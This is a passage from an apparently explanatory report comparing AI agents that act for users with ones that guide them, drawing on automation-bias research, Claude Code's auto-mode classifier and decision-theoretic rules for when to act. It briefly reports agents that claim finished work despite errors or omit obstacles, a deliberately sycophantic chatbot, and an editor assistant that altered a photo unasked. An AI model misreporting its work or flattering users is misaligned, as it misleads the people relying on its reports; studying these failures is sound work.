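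Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak make the same point about the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation if more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. The testers were working in a special environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have felt they had nothing to lose. Some may not have understood the command. People would probably be more careful with their own files, but they would have to be much more careful for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

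People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study in which new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the same study that new users let Claude Code run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that grows with experience. Perhaps experienced users stop checking every action and watch for signs of trouble instead. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some may have turned off requests they never wanted. The figures don't include how many interruptions caught an error.

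People might pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them. Magentic-UI requests approval only when an action may be hard to reverse. It treats scrolling as always safe and uploading a file as always needing approval, and uses a language model to assess actions in between, such as clicking a button. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. With the stock list, the agent would colour cells without requesting approval, but would request it once before emailing the sheet to a supplier.

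### Relying on the agent's own report

A user who doesn't watch the agent work or inspect the sheet still reads the agent's final message. That message may be their only account of what happened, and it comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

In Artificial Analysis' office tests, agents that had made an error usually still reported the work as done. An agent may also leave out an obstacle, such as a missing file, although an obstacle is often the best clue to where a result has gone wrong. For instance, if an agent couldn't read the quantities in a few rows and reported only that it had coloured everything above 40, the manager would have no reason to check those rows.

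Asking the agent to check its work, as two of the Magentic-UI participants did through the chat, has a similar weakness. This may catch a slip, but an agent that has misunderstood the request is likely to check the result against the same misunderstanding. Screenshots of the important steps give the user a more independent way to check, and several participants found them useful for working out what had happened while they weren't watching.

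### Automated checks and undo

If people are poor at this kind of checking, software could do more of it. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

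The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early on. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that it had missed. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89% to 89.6%.

The comparison doesn't count how often the classifier blocked something harmless, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells the product, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

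More importantly for office work, the classifier looks for danger rather than wrong results. It would let the agent colour the total red because doing so is harmless. Catching that error requires testing the result. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes software development as shifting from checks by a person to evidence that the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. Few spreadsheets come with tests, but an agent could write one. For the stock list, it could have Excel count the numbers above 40 in C2 to C200 and compare that count with the number of red cells. Excel's counting function ignores text when it looks for numbers above 40, so C57 would make the two figures differ by one, and the agent would know to look for the cause.

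Such a test is only as good as the agent's understanding of the task. If the agent wrongly believes the quantities run to row 201, its test will probably count the total as well, and the figures will match despite the error. The test also can't establish whether 40 was the right threshold. The user still has to supply that knowledge, but could do so once, by confirming what the test should cover, instead of reading down the column every time.

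Undo makes errors easier to fix, but no less common. If the user can restore the sheet with one click, they don't need to catch a mistake before it happens, and the agent can ask for permission less often. Undoing still takes work, as it did for the users who spent most of their attempts reversing AutoCopilot's changes. Excel's Undo also doesn't cover changes the agent makes to the file by code outside Excel, so the agent should save a copy first. And a person or a test still has to notice the error in time. If the manager has already cancelled an order because C57 was red, restoring the old colours won't reinstate it.

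## Catching errors when the agent instructs

A guided user makes every click and sees how the program responds, while someone supervising an agent can lose track of what it is doing. It therefore seems reasonable to expect guided users to notice mistakes, though whether they do depends partly on what kind of mistake the guide makes.

### Three kinds of wrong guidance

Suppose the guide tells the stock-list user to click a button called Colour by Value. Excel has no such button, so the user has to stop before changing anything in the sheet.

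Suppose the guide tells the user to drag from C2 to C190 and then gives the right directions for the rule. Excel shows no error, and red cells appear down most of the column, but the rule doesn't test the last ten quantities.

The guide can also give correct instructions for the wrong goal. For example, the warehouse manager may want to know which products to stop ordering, and ask how to find those with more than 40 in stock because 40 sounds like a lot. But 45 boxes of screws may last a week, while 30 freezers may last a year. The manager needs a different limit for each product, and a guide that simply accepts the request won't point this out.

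| Wrong guidance | What the user sees | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible step: "Click Colour by Value" | No such button | Looking for the button |
| A wrong step: "Drag from C2 to C190" | A plausible pattern of red cells | Checking the last ten rows |
| A wrong goal: one limit for every product | Exactly the result the guide promised | Asking what the colours are for |

Even when a step is impossible, users learn only that something is wrong, and they may misjudge what it is. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) gave 16 people tasks in Excel and PowerPoint and two assistants based on GPT-4, one of which also drew on the programs' documentation. Nobody finished a task. The researchers rated the instructions only 38% to 66% accurate on average, depending on the assistant and the program.

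Ten participants couldn't match the wrong instructions to anything in the program. P15 searched PowerPoint for a "Zigzag" option that wasn't there, and later said they would doubt themselves before doubting the AI. Six people wondered whether the instructions were for another version of the software. Only three recognised that the model might be wrong. Current models probably refer to nonexistent menus less often, but a user who blames themselves for a missing button will keep looking for it instead of questioning the instructions.

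An agent that teaches people to use spreadsheets could realistically give them wrong steps. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) classifies the mistakes of a model that writes spreadsheet formulas, including taking values from the wrong column and using the wrong threshold. Formulas with these errors still run. In *TableTalk* (2025), evaluators found formula errors in spreadsheets that people had built with either of two AI tools, and some participants had trouble debugging formulas they didn't understand.

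### Automation bias when people press the buttons

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine over other available evidence, either by following its advice or by missing what it fails to flag. A user makes an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as an instruction to include row 201 even though the row is labelled as a total. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the guide didn't flag it, such as the red 12 in C57.

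Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. It is a good test of guiding mode because the participants carried out every action themselves. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the plane passed a marker on the map, they had to press a particular button. There were 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

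Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
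| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, even though the evidence against each one was on the same screen and they knew how to read it. On average, they estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when in fact 94% were. So a user can doubt a guide in general and still not check a particular instruction.

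The aid did improve the students' overall performance, by about five events in 100. A guide that is usually right could similarly raise the average quality of people's work while causing some errors they would not have made alone. Whether such a guide is worth using depends on how much harm those errors do.

The joystick task took up much of the students' attention, so the error rates may be higher than they would be in Excel, where people can work at their own pace. But the students had practised reading the gauges, whereas a novice in Excel may see the evidence of a mistake and not know what it means.

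Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. In related work, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. Users may therefore answer unreliably when asked afterwards whether they checked a step.

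Skitka's team then tried to reduce the errors in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a significant difference. Training helped if it explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among those told only that they must verify. But they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else.

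### Wrong advice from language models

In a more recent experiment, a chatbot sometimes helped people pursue the wrong goal on a computer task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices in machine learning to improve two programs that trained models, each containing four errors the researchers had planted. In one program, for instance, the training data had ten times as many examples of one category as of the other.

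Every participant used two chatbots, both based on GPT-4.1. One agreed with the user's misconceptions about the problem, a behavior called sycophancy, and the other corrected them. When a conversation involved a misconception, people relied on unhelpful advice 47.4% of the time with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of the time with the other. Only the corrective chatbot significantly improved their results. Yet 71% of participants noticed no difference between the two, and on average they rated both equally helpful and reliable.

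The program reported how well the model performed after each change, so these people could see that their results were poor, but they didn't connect this with the chatbot. The researchers had designed the agreeable chatbot to behave that way, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants do. But *Who's the Leader?* (2025) reported a similar pattern with ChatGPT, in which novices who had the wrong idea about the problem asked poor questions and followed irrelevant advice down "rabbitholes".

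### Whether expertise protects people

Bo and colleagues tested only novices, so their experiment can't answer this question. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them suggestions, a fifth of which were wrong.

On the items where GPT-4 was wrong, the tutors made the wrong choice about 70% of the time with its suggestions and 52% without them. For the other group, the figures were about 80% and 54%. The bad advice harmed the tutors' choices substantially, but less than the other group's. The comparison is a weak test of expertise, because the tutors judged praise no better than the other group without AI. The tutors may have been more sceptical rather than more skilled, and they also rejected more of GPT-4's correct suggestions.

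Sánchez describes a clearer test from radiology, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Experience gave some protection against the wrong suggestions, which cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

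Other experiments report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the general public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both figures are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Participants in both studies also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them more willing to disagree with it.

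A guide could encourage the same independence by asking which cells hold the quantities before it gives the range.

People may also check more carefully when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no automation bias in the studies where experts did tasks from their real jobs. Many of the studies that found a bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The warehouse manager has a stake, but it helps them catch only the errors they know enough to recognise.

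Even skilled people can miss subtle errors in real work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that those with more experience tended to read AI-written code more carefully. Still, 99.1% of respondents had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, because it covers all the AI code they had ever accepted.

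### What guiding improves

None of these experiments compared a guide with an acting agent that made the same mistakes. Still, there are good reasons to expect guided users to catch some errors they would miss in a finished file.

Each instruction changes only one or two things, so when the sheet looks wrong, the user has few possible causes to consider. They also see the intermediate states. For example, Excel previews the colours while the user is typing 40, so a red total can appear before they press OK. With formulas, the user sees less because Excel displays only the result, but a guide could have them build a long formula in stages, with each stage in its own column. TableTalk mentions an existing tool that splits formulas this way.

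Guided work also stops whenever the user stops clicking, perhaps because they got a phone call or started to have doubts. The *CowPilot* agent, by contrast, goes ahead unless the user objects within a few seconds.

An agent that only guides the user needs to see the screen but doesn't need standing permission to act. Without that permission, it can't send an email or delete a file while the user is away. Misleading text on a web page or in a document could still influence the agent, though, and reach the user as an ordinary-looking instruction.

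### What guiding adds

Guided users make mistakes even when every instruction is right. *Integrative Object and Pose to Task Detection* (2020) tested an augmented-reality guide for assembly work, and only three users, or 10%, completed the procedure without a mistake on their first attempt. The others picked up the wrong tool, put something in the wrong place or moved on before finishing a step. Similarly, a user guided through Excel might type 400 instead of 40, or let go of the mouse at the wrong row while dragging.

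Small slips add up over a long procedure. If, for illustration, a user makes a slip on 2% of steps, and slips are independent, about a third of 20-step procedures will contain at least one. Many slips are obvious and quick to fix, but the user may not notice the others, and the guide may not mention them. In the live tests for *DigitalCoach*, the model didn't point out learners' mistakes unless they asked.

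An acting agent would make few of these slips. According to *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), AI may reduce typing and copying errors in spreadsheets but introduce systematic errors that it repeats consistently. A guide can expose the user to both kinds of error. It might give the same wrong range for every sheet, and the user might mistype the threshold in one of them.

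A guide could do more to catch users' mistakes. *RegulAR* (2026) presents an augmented-reality assistant that tracks which steps depend on others. When the user makes a mistake, it estimates the effect on later steps and makes its warning more or less prominent to match. In a 12-person study, participants reported better support for recovering from errors than with a language model alone, but these ratings don't show whether more errors were caught.

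Guided work is also slower, which can discourage checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. After 15 guided steps, a user who suspects a mistake in step three may well accept the sheet as it is.

### Responsibility for a directed click

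Suppose the guide tells the manager to delete a worksheet that looks unused, and the formulas in a colleague's report turn out to depend on it. Because the manager clicked Delete, anyone who asks what happened will be told that the manager did it. If an agent had deleted the sheet, the manager could at least say they had only asked for some colours.

People usually hold someone responsible for an action if that person controlled it and could have known its effects. A guided user has control but may lack the knowledge, which may be why they asked for guidance. It seems fair for the manager to answer for what they could have checked, such as whether this was the right file and the colours made sense. But the guide's developer should share responsibility for consequences that only someone who knew Excel could have foreseen, especially if the guide gave no warning. Otherwise, a developer could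 shift the blame for bad advice to the user just by having them make the final click.

Making the click also doesn't ensure that people feel responsible. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds, although they pressed every button themselves. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers made some pilots formally accountable to create this feeling, performance didn't change significantly. Perhaps careful people simply feel more accountable. A notice that the user is responsible for the result may therefore protect the developer without making the user more careful.

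### Helping a novice check

Three design features would probably help a novice catch a guide's mistakes, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

The guide should describe the expected result of each step in terms the user can check. For the stock list, it could say that every product with more than 40 in stock should turn red, and nothing else. The user could then see that the red 12 in C57 is wrong, and that a red total would be too.

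*Mango Mango, How to Let The Lettuce Dry Without A Spinner?* (2023) observed that people who already knew how a step should look were better at spotting an AI cooking assistant's invented instructions. Telling users what result to expect from a step gives some of that knowledge to those who don't have it.

Timely evidence of mistakes also makes people less willing to follow a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of science and logic questions with an AI. An AI that had always been wrong persuaded people 21% of the time when they saw the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't. Excel doesn't mark work as right or wrong, but users can do some of that checking themselves by comparing the result with a clear prediction from the agent.

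For catching errors, a prediction of what an instruction will do is probably more useful than an argument that the instruction is correct. In the tutoring experiment, written reasons made people more likely to accept GPT-4's wrong suggestions. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations made them less accurate, while correct explanations didn't significantly help. Explanations may still help people learn, but users shouldn't treat a convincing one as a check on the instruction. Predictions have limits too, because they come from the same guide as the instructions. A guide that has misunderstood the manager's goal can correctly predict a useless result, so it should also ask what the colours are for.

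The second feature is stating uncertainty, which *DigitalCoach* also recommends. A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives the user nothing to look for, and the students in Skitka's experiments had received one. The guide would help more by saying that it can't tell from the screenshot whether the last quantity is in row 190 or row 200, and asking the user to scroll down and look.

A guide could also decline to give an instruction when it is too unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI's uncertain advice from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more of what they were looking for (false negatives). People may take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a guide that declines should say so and name what it couldn't determine.

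Finally, the guide should warn users before any step they can't undo, such as deleting a worksheet in the desktop version of Excel. It should describe what will be lost, suggest saving a copy, and wait for the user to confirm that they have one. It should keep these warnings for those few steps, because a "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference to Skitka's students.

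## Choosing between the modes and switching during a task

Neither mode suits every step, so someone has to choose between them. A designer can have the user pick a mode before starting, let them pick after seeing what the task involves, or have the agent offer to take over one step at a time. Users know more about the task when they choose later.

### Three ways to offer the choice

Grafana is a program for monitoring computer systems through charts. Users can switch its assistant between modes from a menu in the chat. In Assistant mode, the agent does the work. In Learn mode, according to Grafana's *Use Learn mode*, it asks about the user's role and the problem they want to solve, then suggests lessons based on their own systems. It teaches one concept or action at a time, waits for confirmation before it creates or changes anything, and checks the result afterwards.

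Learn mode explains more than direct instruction does, but leaves the user less to do. When a lesson calls for a new dashboard, the assistant offers to make one and the user replies with something like "Yes, create that dashboard," so someone could finish the lesson knowing what a dashboard is for but not where to click to create one. That may be acceptable in Grafana, where understanding the measurements is probably harder than finding the buttons. A lesson can end with a short assessment, or with the user trying the same procedure on another part of their system.

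Photoshop's AI Assistant lets the user choose between the modes after asking for an edit. According to Adobe Research's *Do it for me, or show me how* (2026), a user who asks for an edit, such as a new background, gets a short list of steps, and the assistant highlights and activates the tools for those steps. The user can then make the edit or have the assistant do it. Users can also choose a mode through the wording of the request. In its help for the desktop beta, Adobe suggests typing "Remove background" to get the edit and "Show me how to remove a background in Photoshop" to get guidance.

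Adobe Research says user studies led to this design. Trung Bui, who helped lead the project, says the team first thought editing mattered most, but users also cared about asking questions and getting step-by-step answers. Some people wanted the agent to do everything, while others wanted to control the editing and learn as they went. Adobe Research doesn't report how many people took part, how many wanted each mode, or whether anyone could edit better on their own afterwards. The studies support offering both modes, but they don't help much in deciding which one a particular user should get.

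An early version of the assistant sometimes acted when guidance would have been safer. Hillary Grigonis tested it for Digital Camera World's *AI can now handle the boring parts of photo and video editing* and found that it answered how-to questions with the steps and the location of the tools. But when Grigonis asked for help with flyaway hairs, it removed the person from the photo. If it had listed the steps instead, Grigonis could have objected before the photo was changed.

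Khurana and colleagues' GuidedCopilot lets users choose one step at a time and correct the values before an automated step runs. For the stock list, it might show "column C" and "40", and the manager could change "column C" to "C2:C200" to leave out the total.

*Cocoa* (2024) describes a similar design for an agent inside a document editor. The agent proposes a plan, and each step has a toggle that assigns it to the user or the agent. In the paper's example, a researcher gives the agent the steps that take a lot of effort but carry little risk, such as searching for papers.

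With Grafana's menu, a user has to choose before knowing how many clicks the job takes, while Photoshop's list gives them that information. Choosing step by step gives the user the most control, since the manager can pick the cells and leave the colours to the agent. It also requires the most decisions, and someone new to a program can't easily tell which steps are worth doing themselves. The agent should probably suggest who does which steps and let the user change that.

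### What the choice should depend on

Khurana and colleagues propose three factors for deciding how much a copilot should automate.

| Factor | Favours acting | Favours guiding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the program | The user knows the program and wants to save time | The program is new to the user |
| Type of task | Simple or repetitive work | Complex decisions, debugging or creative work |
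| Intent | The user wants the result | The user wants to learn |

For experienced users who want some guidance, they recommend a version that adapts to what the user has already done. They think this works best for tasks with a clear goal, such as colouring the stock list.

The framework is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from what participants did and said, and the study didn't vary the factors separately. The second factor may also reflect the weakness of AutoCopilot, which couldn't handle requests with several parts. A better agent could take over many tasks that seemed too complex for AutoCopilot. In creative work, though, people often decide what they want while making it. Someone designing a poster may need to move the title around before knowing where it should go, however good the agent is.

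The factors can also conflict, as they did for the Figma beginner who had no patience for experimenting. Intent should then usually matter more than inexperience, since being new to a program is a reason to learn it only if the person has some use for the skill.

The framework should also include whether the user can undo the step and how much harm an error would do. Colouring cells is easy to reverse, but emailing the stock list to a supplier isn't. Guiding doesn't remove this risk, because a manager who sends the wrong file on a guide's instructions can't recall it either. For a step like this, the choice should depend on who can tell whether it is right. The manager knows which supplier should get the list, while the agent can check that the attachment is the latest version. The agent could therefore prepare the email and leave the manager to read it and press Send.

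*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a rule under which a model passes a decision to a person when its expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Under this rule, uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to hand over. An agent that can't find a menu shouldn't pass the search to a beginner, who will probably do worse. But if it can't tell whether returned goods count as stock, it should ask the manager.

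*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models consider such things. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, judged proposed actions in 156 short scenarios. In each scenario, the model chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent is about to move an image to the Trash in one scenario and delete it permanently in the other.

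Making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs for these two features also differed in some other way. Changing the instruction so that it no longer asked for the action had the clearest effect, reducing how often models acted by at least 78 points in every model. This suggests that models can distinguish "show me how" from "do it" fairly well.

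Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's judgments of proposed actions to predict when it will ask. Explicit rules may help, since the three models that Pochampally tested with a written policy made almost no mistakes. A rule such as "Never send an email without approval" is probably safer than relying on the model to identify emails as hard to take back.

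### Horvitz's rule for when to act

Horvitz (1999) described a way to weigh the drawbacks of each action together with uncertainty about what the user wants. LookOut, the scheduling assistant in the paper, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then decided whether to open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing.

The rule compares the expected value of acting with that of not acting. Suppose the user has a particular goal with probability *p*. Compared with not acting, acting gains *a* if they have that goal and loses *b* if they don't. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, which means that *p* must be greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*).

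An agent can use the same rule to choose between the modes if "not acting" means giving the user the steps. Suppose the manager types, "Can you help me colour the quantities above 40?" This could be a request for the result or for instructions. Suppose acting saves two minutes if the manager wants the result, but wastes one minute if they want instructions, because they have to undo the colours and ask again. The threshold is then 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. If the agent estimates a 60% chance that the manager wants the result, it should colour the quantities itself.

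The threshold is higher for emailing the finished sheet to a supplier. Sending it saves one minute if the manager wants it sent, but leads to 30 minutes of apologies and corrections if they don't. The agent would need to be about 97% sure (30/31) that the manager wants it sent, so 60% is far too low.

Horvitz added asking as a third option, which creates two thresholds. If a question takes *c* of the user's time whatever the answer, asking is better than not acting when *p* is above *c*/*a*, and acting is better than asking when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*b*. The table uses 15 seconds for *c*.

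| | Colour the cells | Email the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the user wants it (*a*) | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Loss if the user doesn't (*b*) | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Act without asking, if asking isn't possible | Above 33% | Above 97% |
| Ask, if asking is possible | Between 12.5% and 75% | Between 25% and 99.2% |

At 60%, the agent should now ask in both cases. A short question is so little trouble that it is worth asking even about a harmless action if the agent is quite unsure.

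The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, while a rushed user loses more if the agent fails to act, which lowers it. LookOut let users specify how good or bad each outcome would be, or set the thresholds directly.

The value of a missed lesson is probably the hardest to set. Suppose a manager who wanted to learn would keep the finished sheet and not ask again. If the designer counts that as a loss of ten minutes, the threshold for colouring the cells rises from 33% to 10/12, or 83%. The agent will act far more often if the designer counts only the minutes saved today and gives the lesson no value.

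The rule also covers only what the user wants, so the agent has to account for its own mistakes separately. If the agent is 98% sure that the manager wants the sheet sent and 98% sure that the sheet is right, the chance that both are true is about 96%, assuming the two are independent. If sending a wrong sheet does as much harm as sending an unwanted one, this 96% falls just short of the 97% threshold.

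An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches an agent should tolerate before it asks a person whose attention is limited. In one example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after six if it is 60. With the stock list, an agent should look for the last row itself before asking where the quantities end, but it can't find out from the list whether the manager wants to learn.

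### When learning saves time

For someone who wants only to save time, the choice depends largely on how often they will do the task. Suppose, for illustration, that the first guided run takes 12 minutes and the user can then do the task unaided in 1.5 minutes, while handing it to an agent takes 3 minutes each time, including writing the request and checking the result.

After *n* uses, learning has taken 12 + 1.5(*n* − 1) minutes and delegating has taken 3*n* minutes. The table also shows an agent that needs only one minute of the user's time.

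| Number of uses | Learn, then work alone | Delegate at 3 minutes | Delegate at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 min | 3 min | 1 min |
| 4 | 16.5 min | 12 min | 4 min |
| 7 | 21 min | 21 min | 7 min |
| 8 | 22.5 min | 24 min | 8 min |
| 20 | 40.5 min | 60 min | 20 min |

With the three-minute agent, the totals are equal after seven uses, and learning saves time from the eighth. A manager who colours a stock list every week reaches the eighth use in about two months. Someone who does it once a year takes most of a decade, and would probably forget the procedure between uses.

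The result depends on how quickly people learn. If the user needs a second guided run of 6 minutes before they can work alone, learning doesn't save time until the eleventh use. But what they learn may also help with other tasks. Someone who understands conditional formatting can use it for prices and delivery dates too, and those uses count towards the total.

With the one-minute agent, learning never saves time, because even a skilled user takes longer than the agent. Such an agent is realistic, since AXIS averaged less than a minute even on the harder Word tasks, although users would also need some time to check its work. When delegating is faster than working unaided, people need another reason to learn, such as being able to judge the agent's work, coping when it isn't available, or wanting the skill for its own sake.

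### Switching during a task

A user may also want to change modes partway through a task. If the manager has ten stock lists to colour, they could do the first with a coach and leave the other nine to the agent. If an eleventh list has a different layout, switching back to the coach would make sense, so that the manager can work out what has to change.

Some people already ask for an explanation first and hand over the work later. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), a study of programmers who use GitHub Copilot with a screen reader, participant P11 liked to discuss a plan or get explanations in Ask mode "before letting Copilot touch my files". Working this way, the programmer gets some of the understanding that guidance provides without typing all of the code, and can change the plan while that is still easy.

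Switching becomes harder once the agent has changed things. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that handing over to a person is most valuable before the agent commits to an action, and that its value may fall as side effects build up. For example, a manager who takes over after the agent has rearranged the columns in a stock list first has to work out what it did.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its work. In both cases, the result depends on whether the agent aborts the action in progress, finishes the current step or reverses what it has done. For example, if the manager interrupts while the agent is colouring the fourth of ten lists, the agent should finish or undo the colouring of that list and then report which lists are done. Otherwise, the manager might assume that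 all four are done.

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examines why people step in while an agent works in a shared creative workspace. Some wanted to see a result early to plan their next task. Others stepped in when the work needed fine adjustments to match their vision. They directed the agent when a change was easier to explain in words, and stopped it altogether when they weren't sure how to intervene. A visible way to take over a single step might therefore save some work that users would otherwise abandon.

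People also differ in how they share control. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) sorts users of web agents into four groups. Hands-off users rarely step in. Takeover users step in seldom and late, and tend to keep control once they have it. Hands-on users step in often and alternate with the agent. Collaborative users step in selectively and consistently hand control back. The researchers set their sorting method to find four groups, so the number is partly their choice, but users' habits were consistent across tasks.

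An agent could use such habits to predict when someone will want control, but it shouldn't assume that they also show what the person wants to learn. A hands-off user may not care how a web form works but may still want to learn Photoshop.

### How these designs fail

A guiding mode, however good, can't help users who never leave the default. *No Two Developers Think Alike* (2026) found that when developers used Copilot on "Autopilot", pasting in a whole task and applying the code it produced, this way of working tended to dominate the task. In the study of screen-reader programmers, participants also used the most automated mode more than any other. Neither study randomly assigned the default, so participants may have been using the mode they wanted. Still, someone who gets a finished result has little reason to look for another mode.

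Product design can strengthen this tendency. In March, Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026) announced the first public beta of the Photoshop assistant, which offered automatic edits and step-by-step guidance side by side. Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026), which announced the desktop version in June, is mainly about handing repetitive work to the assistant. By November, the assistant had a simpler workspace built around typed requests, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe unveils Photoshop 2027 with a host of new AI features*. Users can switch to the full set of tools at any time, but those who stay in the simpler workspace will see less of the program they might have learned.

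Other users may never find the guiding mode. Grafana's *Choose Learn mode* devotes a whole stage of a tutorial to opening the mode menu, selecting Learn and switching back. The menu button shows the name of the current mode, so a newcomer sees "Assistant" and may not realise that lessons exist. Beginners have the most to gain from Learn mode but are probably the least likely to explore an unfamiliar menu. Photoshop avoids much of this problem by putting the steps in the reply to an ordinary request.

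Guidance can also irritate people who didn't want it. Some of Khurana and colleagues' participants found GuidedCopilot's instructions too detailed for tasks they already knew. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reports a similar division over a copilot that taught people to search the web more critically. One participant complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results", while another said the questions "felt like active learning". A third wanted a copilot that stays in the background until called. Evidently no single setting suits everyone. One solution is for the agent to start with a short answer, give more detail when asked, and skip any step the user has already done.

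Finally, people may click through the confirmations that are supposed to keep them involved. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a learner is unlikely to think hard about a harmless one. In Grafana's Learn mode, someone could answer "yes" at every pause and end up with a working dashboard and very little skill. GuidedCopilot's editable values give users something specific to check, but users can also accept those without reading them. A coach would do better to replace some confirmations with questions that can't be answered with "yes", such as which cells the rule should test.

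## Whether an assistant should teach a user who asked only for the result

Someone who doesn't want coaching won't welcome a coach's questions, even if the coach is good. A warehouse manager who types "Colour the quantities above 40" almost certainly wants a coloured sheet. A year from now, they might also be glad to know how conditional formatting works, but they haven't said so. The assistant has to decide whether that possibility justifies teaching them.

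### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It asks Claude to consider what a person wants right now, the goal behind it and their long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to make their own decisions. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Its example supports doing the task for the user, since someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it. The answer changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

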